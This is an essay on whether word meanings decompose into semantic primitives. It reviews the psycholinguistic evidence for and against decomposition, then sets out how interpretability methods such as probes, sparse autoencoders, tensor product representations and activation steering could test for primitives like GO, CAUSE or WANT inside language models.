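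Pitt objects that separate postulates miss what the inferences have in common. He compares using them to a logician's labeling "Bob has a father" as p and "Someone has a father" as q, then adding a rule that p implies q. The rule is correct, but it doesn't show that the same step works for anyone and anything. Similarly, "kill", "melt", "break" and "open" would each need their own postulate, where Jackendoff needs one rule for CAUSE. This is a good reason for a linguist to prefer decomposition, but it is weaker evidence that people decompose word meanings, since they may have plenty of memory for separate rules.

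The experiments examine how people understand sentences. Fodor and colleagues used a method from the psychologist Willem Levelt, in which people rate how closely two words in a sentence are related. If "kill" means "cause to die", then "Mary" in "John killed Mary" is the subject of a hidden "die", and "John" has no direct grammatical relation to "Mary", whereas the two words are directly related in "John hit Mary". People should therefore rate "John" and "Mary" as less closely related in "John killed Mary" than in "John hit Mary".

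Fodor and colleagues first checked that their method could detect differences in meaning that don't depend on definitions. "John ate an apple" relates John to some actual apple, while "John wanted an apple" need not. The ratings reflected this difference, as well as the one between "All of the men left" and "None of the men left". They showed no difference between causative verbs such as "kill" and ordinary ones such as "hit", and Fodor and colleagues concluded that the hidden structure isn't there.

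Pitt's main complaint is that the check showed only that the ratings respond to a kind of difference unrelated to definitions. It left open whether they would respond to a difference inside a word's meaning if there were one. Fodor and colleagues couldn't easily have run a better check, because that would require a verb that everyone agrees has hidden parts, and the dispute is about whether such verbs exist. Pitt also points out that Levelt designed the method to measure syntax, while many theories of decomposition place the parts of a verb's meaning outside syntax.

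So the result counts against the fairly specific hypothesis that people who read "kill" build the grammatical structure of "cause to die" and that their sense of which words belong together reflects that structure. Rappaport Hovav and Levin's templates don't obviously require this hypothesis to be true.

### Reading times

Another way to look for hidden parts in word meanings is to measure reading times. If readers break "kill" into parts every time they see it, they might take longer to read it than a simpler verb. Rayner and Duffy (1986), in *Lexical complexity and fixation times in reading*, recorded readers' eye movements and found no such delay for causative verbs compared with control verbs. Readers did look longer at rare words than at common ones, so the method could detect at least one source of difficulty.

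McKoon and Macfarland (2002), in *Event templates in the lexical representations of verbs*, got a different result by comparing two classes of verbs that both describe changes. Flowers bloom and potatoes rot because of what they are, so the template for these verbs needs only BECOME. Concrete crumbles and missiles explode because something else makes them, so the template also needs CAUSE. McKoon and Macfarland matched the classes for frequency, length, number of senses and how easily people could picture the action. Then they ran four experiments with students:

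| Task | People | Verbs with CAUSE | Verbs without CAUSE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject nonsense such as "Some painters germinate medals" | 20 | 1,885 ms | 1,752 ms | 133 ms |
| Read three-word sentences such as "The flowers bloomed" | 62 | 1,664 ms | 1,557 ms | 107 ms |
| Read sentences with an object, such as "The storm eroded the beach" | 12 | 2,561 ms | 2,405 ms | 156 ms |
| Decide whether a string of letters is a word | 78 | 761 ms | 728 ms | 33 ms |

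All four differences were statistically significant. The delay also appeared in sentences like "The concrete crumbled", which don't mention a cause. McKoon and Macfarland take this to mean that each verb has one template, which people use whatever the sentence looks like.

Gruber and Gibson (2004) objected to an earlier study by McKoon and Macfarland because sentences with different verbs describe different situations, some more plausible than others. This objection is weaker against the 2002 experiments, because the nonsense sentences used the same nouns with both classes of verb, raters found the three-word sentences about equally plausible, and a single word on a screen doesn't describe a situation. Word association is a bigger concern. "Flowers" and "bloom" are more closely associated than most of the noun-verb pairs in the other class. When McKoon and Macfarland compared only 12 sentences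 with similar association ratings, the 107 ms difference fell to 66 ms.

McKoon and Macfarland conclude that their data refute Fodor's claim that there is no evidence for decomposition. The data are evidence for decomposition, but they don't identify the parts. They list several possible reasons for the delay, including the CAUSE relation, the extra event, and the extra choice about which participant belongs to which event. *Lexical Decomposition in Understanding Italian and English Motion Verb* (Bandecchi and Keane, 2013) uses templates from the same theory but gives "bloom" and "rot" a bare STATE, without BECOME. The reading times fit that analysis just as well. Fodor could also have said that "crumble" makes readers wonder what caused the crumbling, because they know that things seldom crumble by themselves.

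Gennari and Poeppel (2003), in *Processing correlates of lexical semantic complexity*, compared verbs for events with verbs for states, which have no causal structure. People took longer to decide whether event verbs were words, and longer to read them in sentences shown one piece at a time at the reader's own pace.

This result has not held up well. Levinson, Raju and colleagues (2025), in *Multitasking Events in English*, reused Gennari and Poeppel's sentences, such as "The young detective inspected the crime scene" and "The young detective disliked his senior partner". They tested 75 people on self-paced reading, 131 on judging whether a sentence still makes sense, and 48 on a "maze" task, where readers choose the next word from two options. None of the three tasks showed a significant delay for event verbs, or for "chipped the tiles" compared with "banged the tiles", a contrast from a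 2011 study by McKoon and Jessica Love.

These null results don't exclude a small effect. In self-paced reading, Levinson and colleagues estimated that event verbs took 0.6% longer, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, so a true delay of 3% would fit their data. In the maze task, the estimate was 4%, and a delay of 9% would fit. McKoon and Macfarland's effects averaged about 7% in their first three experiments. Nobody in the 2025 project reran those experiments, one of which had only 12 participants.

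Two effects from a 2010 study by Jonathan Brennan and Liina Pylkkänen did replicate in the maze task, the only task in which Levinson and colleagues tested them. One was a delay for verbs like "cherished" after "within minutes", a phrase that makes readers treat a lasting feeling as one that starts suddenly. In the other, which bears more directly on hidden parts, people took about 12% longer over the verb in "the critic angered the popular actress" than in "the critic hated the popular actress". The difference remained after Levinson and colleagues controlled for how predictable each verb was, as estimated by the language model GPT-2. Template theorists would expect this delay, because angering somebody means causing a feeling. But chipping a tile also means causing a change, and Levinson and colleagues point out that only the "angered" contrast replicated. The reason might be that the person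 who has the feeling is the object of "angered", where readers may not expect her.

Stringer (2012) describes an experiment that manipulated components of verbs' meanings and found that children as young as two years and ten months used accurate syntax. He infers that children acquire verb concepts piece by piece, so the concepts must have pieces. If he is right, the pieces are ones that matter to grammar, as template theorists claim, but NSM's supporters claim much more than that.

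### What a definition leaves out

If the sky is blue, then it is coloured, so a full definition of "blue" would have to be "coloured, and also X". Fodor and colleagues point out that English has no X that would complete this definition. The only thing that separates blue from the other colours seems to be that it is blue. Definitions of many other words also leave something out. For example, "melt" may mean causing something to become liquid, but that would also cover turning steam into water, which isn't melting.

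Template theorists expect part of a word's meaning to resist decomposition, and they put that part in the root. McKoon and Macfarland describe the template as only a skeleton on which speakers build a sentence. The template for "break" contains CAUSE, BECOME and the root BROKEN, which nobody tries to define. A template theorist can therefore agree with Fodor about the thousands of roots and disagree with him only about the few operators around them. This position is much narrower than the claim that word meanings are built from primitives, and it depends on being able to say where the template ends and the root begins. Rappaport Hovav and Levin's own view that roots affect grammar, as with "throw" and "ship", makes that boundary harder to draw.

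Pitt takes a position in between. He distinguishes words that have no definition from words whose meanings have no parts. The meaning of "blue" could contain COLOURED as a component even though no list of further conditions would complete the definition. If he is right, the failed definitions Fodor collects don't show that word meanings are unstructured.

NSM's supporters can't leave part of a word's meaning unanalysed, because an explication is supposed to express all of it. Wierzbicka explains "blue" partly by comparison with the sky. This helps identify the colour, but it relies heavily on the reader's memory of what the sky looks like, so a reader who has never seen the sky would learn little from it.

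### Languages that seem to lack a prime

Unlike the other theories, NSM also claims that every language can express every prime. Jürgen Bohnemeyer, a linguist who studies Yukatek Maya in Mexico, argued in 1998 that the language has no words for BEFORE and AFTER. It has no tense either. Speakers indicate whether an event is complete or still going on, and listeners work out the order. English speakers sometimes do the same, as in "She finished her coffee and left", where the order is clear without "after".

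If Yukatek has neither BEFORE nor AFTER, its speakers can't write NSM explications for much of their own vocabulary. The simplified explication of "give" needed both, and it is hard to see how anyone could explicate a change without them.

Goddard and Wierzbicka usually answer such objections by looking for a word with two senses, as Wierzbicka did with the Warlpiri word for "things". In Yukatek, a natural candidate is the expression that marks an event as finished, which might mean "finish" in some sentences and AFTER in others. To show this, they would need to find a grammatical difference between the two uses, or a sentence in which the expression means AFTER although nothing has finished. Otherwise Bohnemeyer's account is simpler, since it requires only one sense and ordinary inference.

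A similar dispute concerns Pirahã, a language spoken in the Brazilian Amazon. Daniel Everett claimed in 2005 that it has no number words and no word for "all", although NSM counts ONE, TWO and ALL as primes. Wierzbicka replied that his translations overlooked words with more than one meaning. In 2008, Michael Frank, Everett and colleagues showed Pirahã speakers a set of objects and removed the objects one at a time. Some speakers began using the word linguists had translated as "one" when six objects were left. A defender of NSM could say that the word means ONE in some contexts and "few" in others, but would again need independent evidence for the two senses.

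Bohnemeyer suggested in 2003 that NSM could drop the requirement that every language have a word or phrase for each prime. AFTER could then be a basic concept for Yukatek speakers even if they have no word for it. His counterexample would no longer refute the theory, but linguists would lose their best way to check the list of primes, because they can't look for concepts in the field as directly as they can look for words.

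Even if Bohnemeyer and Everett are right that BEFORE and ONE are not universal, both could still be basic for speakers of English. Their lack of universality would therefore matter less to a researcher studying a model trained mostly on English text than to Wierzbicka.

### From people to models

A language model learns from text that people wrote. If people build verbs out of parts, and the parts affect which sentences they use, the text will contain patterns that reflect those parts. For example, "give", "lend" and "sell" will appear in similar sentences, and a model that represented what the three verbs share could predict all of them better. This is probably the best reason to expect linguists' primitives in a model, but it is weaker if Fodor is right that people don't build verbs out of parts.

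A language model could decompose verbs even if people don't. After "John killed Mary", a story seldom describes Mary as alive the next morning, whether people store DIE inside KILL or connect the two with a meaning postulate. Learning this connection helps a model predict text. The model might learn it by giving "kill", "drown" and "poison" a component in common, since one shared component can take less capacity than many separate rules.

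Conversely, people might decompose "melt" while a model trained on their sentences gives it a single entry, as it does thousands of other words, and predicts the text equally well. Different internal arrangements can produce the same predictions, so even good evidence about readers wouldn't settle how the model represents the word. The reading-time method also doesn't work on a standard language model, which runs every token through the same layers and spends no longer on "crumbled" than on "bloomed" if each is one token.

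The answer may also vary by verb. If Harley is right, the meaning of "melt" includes a separate end state for English speakers, but the meaning of "kill" does not. A model could have the same split or the opposite one.

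## How a linguistic primitive becomes a claim about activations

None of the linguists' theories includes vectors, so a researcher looking for WANT in a language model has to add several assumptions.

A researcher looking for WANT in a model first decides which texts contain it. "Ben wanted a sandwich" does, and "Ben hoped for a sandwich" probably does too, since an explication of "hope" would be hard to write without WANT. Then she decides where in the model to look. A model with 32 layers computes 32 activations for every token, so a ten-token sentence gives her 320 places to look. She also has to assume a shape for the representation, such as a direction, and a rule by which WANT combines with the rest of the sentence.

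If she doesn't find WANT, any of these assumptions could be at fault, and NSM's supporters could fairly object that she looked in the wrong layer. As a precaution, she could settle her choices in advance and test them on a property that the model almost certainly represents, such as whether a text is in French. If her method misses French, its failure to find WANT is very weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

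With these assumptions added, a theory of primitives makes four predictions about a model:

1. Each primitive has its own direction, or its own small subspace, in the activations.
2. The direction is the same whatever the word, the context or the language.
3. A researcher can rebuild the model's representation of a complex meaning from its primitives.
4. Altering one primitive changes the model's behaviour in the way the theory implies and leaves other behaviour alone.

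Each of these could also come true for reasons that have nothing to do with primitives, so each needs its own controls.

### A direction or a small subspace

A single direction suits a concept that is either present or absent, but it suits Jackendoff's label for the kind of location less well, because that label has four values. A single line would put those values in order, perhaps with ownership between place and property, and nothing in his theory supports any order.

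A subspace allows variation along several directions. Researchers usually describe it as the set of points Lq + b, where L contains k perpendicular directions, q is a list of k distances, one along each direction, and b is the centre. A researcher can estimate b by averaging the activations for her examples.

Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, compared ten ways of locating a concept in four models. Their six concepts were animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years, none of which is a semantic primitive. They picked random points s from the region that each method had found, and moved the model's activation h towards them:

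h′ = (1 − α)h + αs

Another language model then graded the resulting text on whether it mentioned the concept, was fluent and still followed the original instruction. It also extracted the examples used, so that for the concept of animals, a method that produced only mammals would score lower than one that also produced birds and reptiles. The combined score runs from 0 to 2.

In Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, five methods that recover a subspace with a centre scored between 1.54 and 1.59, while two methods that recover a single direction scored 1.04 and 0.68. Appapogu and colleagues also tried moving in random directions around the centre of a concept, such as animals or countries, and that scored 1.39. So in this model, most of the subspace methods' advantage came from knowing the centre, and the particular directions added a little. In the other three models, random directions did much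 worse.

A researcher who steered with a subspace for WANT and compared the result only with an unsteered model could easily attribute to the subspace's directions an effect that came from its centre. Comparing the result with that of a random subspace with the same centre and number of dimensions controls for this.

Models might represent some concepts along a curve rather than a straight line. For days of the week, a closed curve through all seven days scored 1.93 in Gemma 3 27B, against 1.33 for each of the single-direction methods. BEFORE, NOW and AFTER also have a natural order, so a straight line might be the wrong shape for them.

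Another problem is that a probe can learn the task itself. Suppose the researcher's examples of WANT all use "want", "wish" or "crave". A probe with thousands of parameters could learn to group these verbs even if the activations record only which verb is present. The grouping would then exist in the probe and not in the model.

She can check for this by training on some verbs and testing on others. She can also sort verbs into two random groups, train the same kind of probe to tell the groups apart, and test it on new sentences with the same verbs. If this probe does nearly as well as the one for WANT, her original result shows only that the activations identify verbs.

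### The same direction across words, contexts and languages

A direction that responds to the word "want" is not evidence that the model represents the concept WANT. To separate the word from the concept, a researcher needs sentences that have one without the other. "He wanted for nothing" contains the word but means he lacked nothing. "She pressed her nose against the bakery window" suggests wanting without using the word.

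Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, ran this control for emotions. Earlier studies had located emotions in models using sentences such as "I was devastated", which leaves open whether the models represented grief or just the word. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short scenes without emotion words. One describes a table set for two with one plate untouched. The scenes covered eight emotions, each across three topics. Grief, for example, appeared in scenes about a death, a ruined career and the end of a relationship, so a probe could not succeed by recognising the topic.

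In all six models Keeman tested, probes separated the emotional scenes from neutral ones on the same topics almost perfectly. Probes that classified the emotion scored 1–7% lower on his scenes than on texts with emotion words, and the drop was under 2% in the larger models. Some of the drop may not be due to vocabulary, because the texts with emotion words came from a crowdsourced collection and differed from his scenes in other ways too.

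He also copied activations from texts with emotion words into the model's processing of scenes without such words. This improved the model's labelling of the scenes whichever emotion the activations came from, so they seem to have conveyed that the scene was emotional, but not which emotion it involved.

A direction for WANT that still responds when the word is removed might likewise represent only that the text is about somebody's state of mind, in which case it would respond equally to THINK, KNOW and FEEL. The researcher therefore needs to compare WANT with its closest neighbours on the list as well as with sentences about the weather.

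The prediction also has to hold across languages. Spanish speakers use "querer" for wanting, but "te quiero" means "I love you". The researcher therefore has to decide which uses of "querer" express WANT before she looks at the model. Otherwise, she could set aside every sentence that didn't fit as another sense of the word.

In *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025) looked at what a small Gemma model represents in common across languages. They took definitions of terms such as "author" from several formal vocabularies about conferences and machine-translated them into French and Chinese. For each definition, they kept only the SAE features active in both English and the translation. They then checked whether an existing reference list treats terms with similar features as equivalent.

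With short English definitions, the correlation was 0.09. It rose to 0.39 using only the entries shared with French, and to 0.33 using only those shared with Chinese. With longer definitions, it rose from 0.18 to only 0.20 with French, but to 0.35 with Chinese. Entries shared across languages therefore seem to carry more of the meaning, but they are not obviously concepts. For one definition of "author", three entries remained, and their automatic descriptions mention the token "Sant", numerical outputs and the letter "N". It would help to know how much the correlation rises if one discards the same number of entries at random.

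### Jackendoff's GO

Jackendoff's GO is an unusually sharp case. If it is a direction in a model, the same direction should serve for moving to a place, passing to an owner and acquiring a property. Jackendoff supplies most of the sentences a researcher would need:

| | Place | Owner | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| GO | The train went to Texas | The inheritance went to Philip | The metal turned red |
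| STAY | Stanley remained in Africa | The iguana stayed in Max's possession | The metal remained red |
| BE | Max is in Africa | Max owned an iguana | The metal was red |

The researcher would write many sentences of each kind. In the first column, she would subtract the average activation for STAY and BE from the average for GO to get a direction for going to a place. She would do the same in the other two columns and compare the three directions. She needs the STAY sentences because they also describe events, and without them she might find a direction that only separates events from states.

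The usual measure of similarity is the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero. A cosine of 0.3 between the place and owner directions would be far above chance, but only 9% of the squared length of one direction would lie along the other. Jackendoff's claim requires more than a shared component of this kind. A fairer baseline than random directions would be the similarity between GO for places and STAY for owners, since all the directions might share something unrelated to going.

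Her sentences also need to separate GO from the verb "go". "The train went to Texas" and "The inheritance went to Philip" share both "went" and "to", so a model that tracked only words would represent them similarly. The sentence about the metal turning red is a better test, as are "Will inherited a million dollars" and "The ice became mushy", because they express GO without either word. Conversely, "Dinner went well" contains the verb without expressing GO, since nothing changes place, owner or state. She also needs to match tense, because two of the BE sentences in the table are in the past tense and one is in the present.

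Even if all three directions matched after these controls, they might represent BECOME instead of GO. To tell which, the researcher has to find out whether the model represents a starting point, which requires finding out how it represents who or what fills each role.

### Rebuilding a complex meaning

The simplest version of the third prediction is that a model's representation of "lend" is a weighted sum of the directions for its primitives. If the researcher chooses the weights that best fit each activation, even a meaningless list of directions will reproduce some of the variance. On average, 65 random directions in a layer with 4,096 dimensions reproduce 65/4,096 of it, or about 1.6%. The 65 directions along which activations vary the most reproduce as much as any list of 65 can. The researcher has to compare the result for the primes with both of these figures.

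She should also run the same test on other lists, such as the directions for 65 common nouns and verbs. If the directions for words like "dog", "house" and "run" rebuild the model's other meanings as well as those for primes like WANT and KNOW, the primes have no special status in the model.

A stricter method uses the linguist's analysis of each verb into primitives. The researcher estimates the primitives' directions from the activations for "give", "sell" and some other verbs, then predicts the activation for "lend" using only those directions and the analysis of "lend". As a control, she swaps the analyses between verbs, so that "lend" gets the one for "melt". If the predictions are just as accurate after the swap, the linguist's analyses did not improve them.

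Addition fails, however, as soon as the order of the participants matters. Suppose a model represents Anna as a = (1, 2) and Ben as b = (3, 1), and adds the same third vector for teaching to any sentence about it. Leaving that third vector out, "Anna teaches Ben" gives

(1, 2) + (3, 1) = (4, 3)

and "Ben teaches Anna" gives

(3, 1) + (1, 2) = (4, 3)

No probe, however powerful, could recover from (4, 3) which of them is the teacher.

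The model could avoid this by having one vector for Anna as a teacher and an unrelated one for Anna as a learner. But then nothing it learned about Anna in one role would help in the other, and the number of vectors would grow with every new role.

### Tensor product representations

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky published another solution in 1990, called a *tensor product representation*. It has one vector for each *filler*, such as Anna or Ben, and one for each role. To bind a filler to a role, it multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role, which is called the outer product and written ⊗. It then adds up the results:

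E = f_1 ⊗ r_1 + f_2 ⊗ r_2 + … + f_n ⊗ r_n

Let the teacher role be (1, 0) and the learner role (0, 1). Writing each matrix as a list of its rows, "Anna teaches Ben" becomes

[[1, 0], [2, 0]] + [[0, 3], [0, 1]] = [[1, 3], [2, 1]]

and "Ben teaches Anna" becomes

[[3, 0], [1, 0]] + [[0, 1], [0, 2]] = [[3, 1], [1, 2]]

The two matrices differ, and each contains both names. The first column of the first matrix is (1, 2), so Anna is the teacher. Reading out a filler this way is called *unbinding*.

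Roles don't need to be perpendicular for this to work. If the learner role were (1, 1) instead, "Anna teaches Ben" would give [[4, 3], [3, 1]], and neither column would be Anna. Multiplying that matrix by (1, −1) gives (4 − 3, 3 − 1) = (1, 2), which is Anna. The vector (1, −1) works because its product with the teacher role is 1 and its product with the learner role is 0. Such a vector exists for every role as long as no role is a combination of the others.

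This complicates the second prediction. WANT is the main event in "Anna wanted to leave" and a reason in "Anna left because Ben wanted it". A model could use the same filler for WANT in both sentences and bind it to different roles. If the two roles are perpendicular, so are the two filler-role products. A researcher who compared directions would then conclude that the model had two unrelated concepts, and an SAE might well give WANT two separate entries. The filler should stay the same across contexts once it is unbound from its role.

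Unbinding can also help tell GO from BECOME. In "The train traveled from Detroit to Cincinnati", Jackendoff calls Detroit the *Source*. In "Harry gave the book to the library", the Source is Harry, who is also the subject of the sentence. If Jackendoff's analysis holds for the model, a vector that reads out the starting point in sentences about travel should also read out the previous owner in sentences about giving. An analysis based on BECOME gives no reason to expect this. The test should include both "Max gave Joe the money" and "Joe received the money from Max". Max is the Source in both but the subject only in the first, so a vector that reads out "Max" in both would be tracking more than the subject.

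### What the August 2026 study found

The idea that networks learn such representations without anyone building them in is several years old. *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018) fitted tensor products to recurrent networks, an older type of language network that reads one token at a time. The fit was very close for networks trained to reproduce sequences of symbols. The paper was more cautious about networks trained on sentences, suggesting that the usual training tasks might not be enough to produce robust structure.

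In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (August 2026), Zhang and McCoy extended this to current models. They used sentences of the form "the ⟨subject⟩ will ⟨verb⟩ the ⟨object⟩", with 77 occupations for the subject and object and five verbs, such as "see" and "teach". All combinations make 29,645 sentences. They tested three language models, reading the last layer at the final full stop, and three embedding models, which turn a whole sentence into one vector.

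For each model, they learned a vector for every word and role, and a matrix W and offset c that convert the tensor product into an activation:

h ≈ W vec(E) + c

Here vec(E) is the matrix E written as one long list. The formula has to predict the activation from the three words and their roles alone.

They then derived an SAE from the fitted formula. To build the entry for "linguist as subject", they approximately undid W, unbound the subject role, and measured how well the result matched the vector for "linguist". They set negative values to zero, as an ordinary SAE does. Doing this for each of the 77 subjects, 77 objects and five verbs gave 159 entries without any SAE training.

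| Model | Variance predicted from the words | Variance rebuilt by derived SAE | Variance rebuilt by trained SAE | Quality of derived entries | Quality of trained entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT (embedding) | 94% | 93% | 98% | 99.8% | 72.5% |
| EmbeddingGemma (embedding) | 92% | 97% | 99% | 100.0% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (embedding) | 90% | 92% | 98% | 99.5% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71% | 99% | 97% | 94.9% | 94.1% |
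| OLMo-2-13B | 64% | 98% | 98% | 99.3% | 94.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74% | 98% | 99% | 99.9% | 97.9% |

Quality is the chance that an entry is more active on a sentence with its concept than on one without it, so guessing would give 50%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the trained SAEs because they learned their entries without labels. Zhang and McCoy then matched each SAE entry to the concept it tracked best.

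In the language models, the formula predicts 64–74% of the variance, while the derived SAE reconstructs 98–99%. The SAE's task is easier because it receives the activation as input and can adjust the strength of every entry. The lower figure is more relevant to the third prediction. These sentences differ only in their three words, so the variance the formula misses must come from imperfect fitting or from interactions between the words. For example, the model may represent a judge teaching a chef as more than the combination of "judge", "teach" and "chef" in their roles.

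Better evidence for shared fillers comes from a test on the embedding models. Zhang and McCoy removed every training sentence in which any of seven nouns was the subject or any of seven others was the object. If a model had unrelated vectors for "professor as subject" and "professor as object", the formula could not predict the missing one. On sentences with the missing combinations, the formula still explained 95% of the variance on average, compared with 97% on ordinary test sentences. Shared fillers would produce such a small drop, although the score also benefits from most of each sentence being familiar.

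They also derived probes from the formula. In EmbeddingGemma, the derived probe identified the subject correctly in 100% of test sentences, compared with 99.8% for an ordinary trained probe. In ModernBERT, the figures were 89.6% and 99.3%. Guessing among the 77 occupations would be right about 1.3% of the time. These results partly address the worry about probes that learn the task, because the derived probes for subjects and objects must share word vectors and are not trained separately. But the formula was itself learned from labelled sentences.

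The study also includes a trained network in which linear probes miss information. A small recurrent network learned to reverse sequences of six numbers perfectly. A linear probe on its final state could identify the first number only 58.7% of the time. Yet when Zhang and McCoy replaced that state with one built from their formula, the network still produced the correct sequence 99.96% of the time.

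The main limitation for a theory of primitives is that the fillers are whole words. The study treats "teach" as one item and doesn't test whether the models break it down into CAUSE and KNOW. The researchers also chose the roles by hand, and every sentence has the same form.

Jackendoff's formulas would need nested roles, since in CAUSE(PHIL, GO(THE BILL, PHIL, LYN)), Lyn is the endpoint of an event inside another event. The study has no nesting. Nesting could make the representation very large, because each level multiplies its size. With fillers of 128 numbers and roles of four, a simple binding has 512 numbers, one level of nesting has 2,048, and two levels have 8,192. A model can compress these into a smaller activation, and the recurrent networks in the study evidently did. Zhang and McCoy say they have no principled explanation for why they could undo the compression as well as they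 did.

### Changing one primitive at a time

The last prediction is about behaviour. Zhang and McCoy tested their formula with *activation patching*, which means copying an activation from one run of a model into another. One prompt says that the linguist will see the student and continues "the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "linguist". A second prompt replaces the linguist with an actor. Copying the right activation from the first run into the second changes the answer from "actor" to "linguist".

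They then repeated the experiment with activations calculated by swapping the subject in their formula, which saves a run of the model. In all three language models, the calculated and copied activations had almost identical effects at every layer and position. The average difference was at most 0.0014 on the scale they used to measure how far the answer changes. The binding of words to roles therefore seems to affect the models' behaviour, at least in sentences of this form.

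To test for a primitive, the researcher needs to know in advance which of the model's answers should change when the primitive is removed or replaced. Jackendoff's rules of inference help because they separate what each primitive contributes. For example, "Phil gave the bill to Lyn" contains both CAUSE and GO. If the researcher could remove CAUSE and leave GO, the model should still answer that Lyn has the bill, but no longer that Phil brought this about. If she replaced GO with STAY, the model should answer that Phil still has the bill. The same replacement should make it answer that a train described as leaving Detroit is still there, and that a piece of metal described as changing colour is still its original colour.

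Some of these changes could have other causes. Any large push on the activations might confuse the model, so she should try random directions of the same length. She should also ask questions that neither primitive affects, such as what Phil gave or what the capital of France is. Appapogu and colleagues found that texts with more of the target concept tended to follow the original instruction less well, so she should compare directions at strengths that do similar damage to unrelated answers.

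The push might also just make certain words more likely. A model steered towards STAY could start writing "kept" and "remained" without changing its account of who owns what. Asking "Who has the bill now?" avoids this, since the answer is a name. The result would be most convincing if each edit changed only the answer to its own question. If removing CAUSE also stopped the model from answering that Lyn has the bill, the researcher would have no grounds for saying that the model represents CAUSE and GO as separate parts of giving.

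## What tests of linguistic primitives have found

The most direct test of semantic primes in a model's activations concerns emotions. Emotions are a favorable case for NSM, whose supporters have explicated many emotion words. A simplified, illustrative explication of "guilt" might be "someone thinks: 'I did something bad'; because of this, this someone feels something bad". For "anger", the thought would become "someone else did something bad", with an added line about wanting to do something about it. If a model builds guilt and anger from parts like these, changing who did the bad thing should turn one into the other.

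Psychologists have a rival list of parts. According to *appraisal theory*, emotions come from how people evaluate a situation, for example whether it is pleasant, whether it was sudden and who was responsible. This theory also predicts that guilt will turn into anger when responsibility moves to somebody else, so seeing this happen in a model would not show which list is right.

### Steering with appraisals

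Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, looked for appraisals in ten models from five families. They used 6,800 short descriptions of events, whose writers had picked one of 13 emotions and rated the event on 23 appraisals. Each model read a description and had to name the emotion as its next word. The researchers kept only the descriptions on which the model agreed with the writer, at least 2,700 per model, so the results cover only cases the models got right.

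They first trained probes to read the emotion from the activations. Accuracy levelled off around the middle layers in every model (layer 10 of 16 in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta). Copying activations from one description to another could also transfer the emotion. Copying only the output of attention, the part of a layer that gathers information from other tokens, worked in Llama 3.2 1B at about layers 9 to 11.

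They then trained a separate probe for each appraisal to get its direction. These directions overlap, so before steering they removed from each one the part that the others could reproduce, and scaled the remainder to length 1. Suppose the direction for pleasantness is (1, 0) and the one for other people's responsibility is (0.6, 0.8). Removing the overlap from the second leaves (0, 0.8), which scales to (0, 1). Steering along (0, 1) raises the reading for responsibility without changing the reading for pleasantness.

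At layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B, the results mostly fit appraisal theory. Raising pleasantness produced more answers of "joy" and "pride", while lowering it produced more "sadness", "guilt" and "anger". Raising other people's responsibility produced more "anger", and lowering it produced more "guilt". The same changes gave implausible answers in early layers and had no effect in late ones. The result of raising pleasantness and other people's responsibility together is hard to interpret. The theory would predict joy. The researchers report more joy in their chart caption, but pride and no joy in their text.

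Altering one appraisal changed the model's behaviour roughly as the theory implies, which is evidence for the fourth prediction, applied to appraisals instead of primes. But the evidence comes from a single model with about a billion parameters, and the behaviour is a choice among emotion words. Tak and colleagues recommend testing whether this kind of steering damages other abilities, which is the other half of the prediction. They also leave open whether the model derives emotions from appraisals, derives appraisals from emotions, or merely represents two things that tend to occur together.

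Their comparison of directions also counts against a simple version of the third prediction, that a model's emotions are sums of appraisals. The emotion and appraisal directions were most similar in the early layers and almost perpendicular in the last one. A sum of several directions cannot be perpendicular to all of them. So even if the model starts from appraisals, its late layers seem to represent emotions in some other way.

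### Steering with semantic primes

*Semantic Primes as Explanans for Emotion in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that although researchers can find representations of emotions in many models, it is circular to explain how a model handles fear by pointing to its representation of fear. Dimensions of emotion, it argues, are also somewhat arbitrary and need explaining themselves. Primes might avoid the problem, because NSM holds that they cannot be explained any further.

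The experiments covered Llama-1B, Gemma-2B, Gemma-9B and OLMo-7B, which match models in the appraisal study by family and size. The abstract makes three claims:

- The primes are recoverable from inside the models.
- On one reference model, a direction based on primes controls emotion about three times as strongly, and twice as selectively, as the best direction based on appraisals.
- The model treats an explication written in primes as interchangeable with the corresponding emotion.

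The abstract gives no accuracy figures for the first claim. Even with high accuracy, recoverability would only weakly support the first prediction, that each prime has its own direction.

The steering result is more interesting because it compares the primes with a serious alternative. Before putting much weight on it, I would want to know several things that aren't clear from the abstract, including the strength of the push. If the effect grows in proportion to the push, tripling the push triples the effect. The selectivity result is less exposed to this problem because it compares effects on the target with effects on other things, although a stronger push can change that ratio too.

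List length alone would give the primes only a small advantage. There are 65 primes and 23 appraisals, so a search for the best direction in each list has more chances with the primes. But if all the effects were random and normally distributed around zero, the best of 65 would beat the best of 23 by only about a fifth on average, far short of a factor of three.

A more serious worry is that the two lists partly describe the same things. Judging an event to be pleasant is close to thinking that something GOOD is happening, and blaming somebody else is close to thinking that SOMEONE ELSE did something BAD. A direction for BAD might perform better than a direction for unpleasantness because the researchers had better examples of it, even if the model doesn't represent the situation in terms of NSM's primes. The comparison would also favor the prime direction if researchers removed the appraisal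 direction's overlap with other appraisals, as in the 2025 experiments, but kept the prime direction's overlap with other primes.

The charge of circularity also applies, in part, to the primes, because FEEL is one of them and explications of emotions rely on it. If the successful direction mostly represents feeling something bad, then it explains fear by a bad feeling, which is only slightly better than explaining fear by fear. Speakers may have no simpler way to explain FEEL, as NSM's supporters could reply, but a model could still compute it from other features that have no names.

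A harder test would avoid FEEL, GOOD and BAD. The explications of guilt and anger differ in who did the bad thing, so a researcher could change only that part and see whether the model's answer changes from "guilt" to "anger". The researcher would need to track which participant did what, because a direction for SOMEONE ELSE would be active in both kinds of story if a second person appears. Success would be much better evidence that the model uses something like the explication.

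As for the third claim, a model that understands English should be able to match a good paraphrase to its word, and presumably a dictionary definition too. The result would be evidence for primes only if explications worked better than other descriptions of similar length and accuracy.

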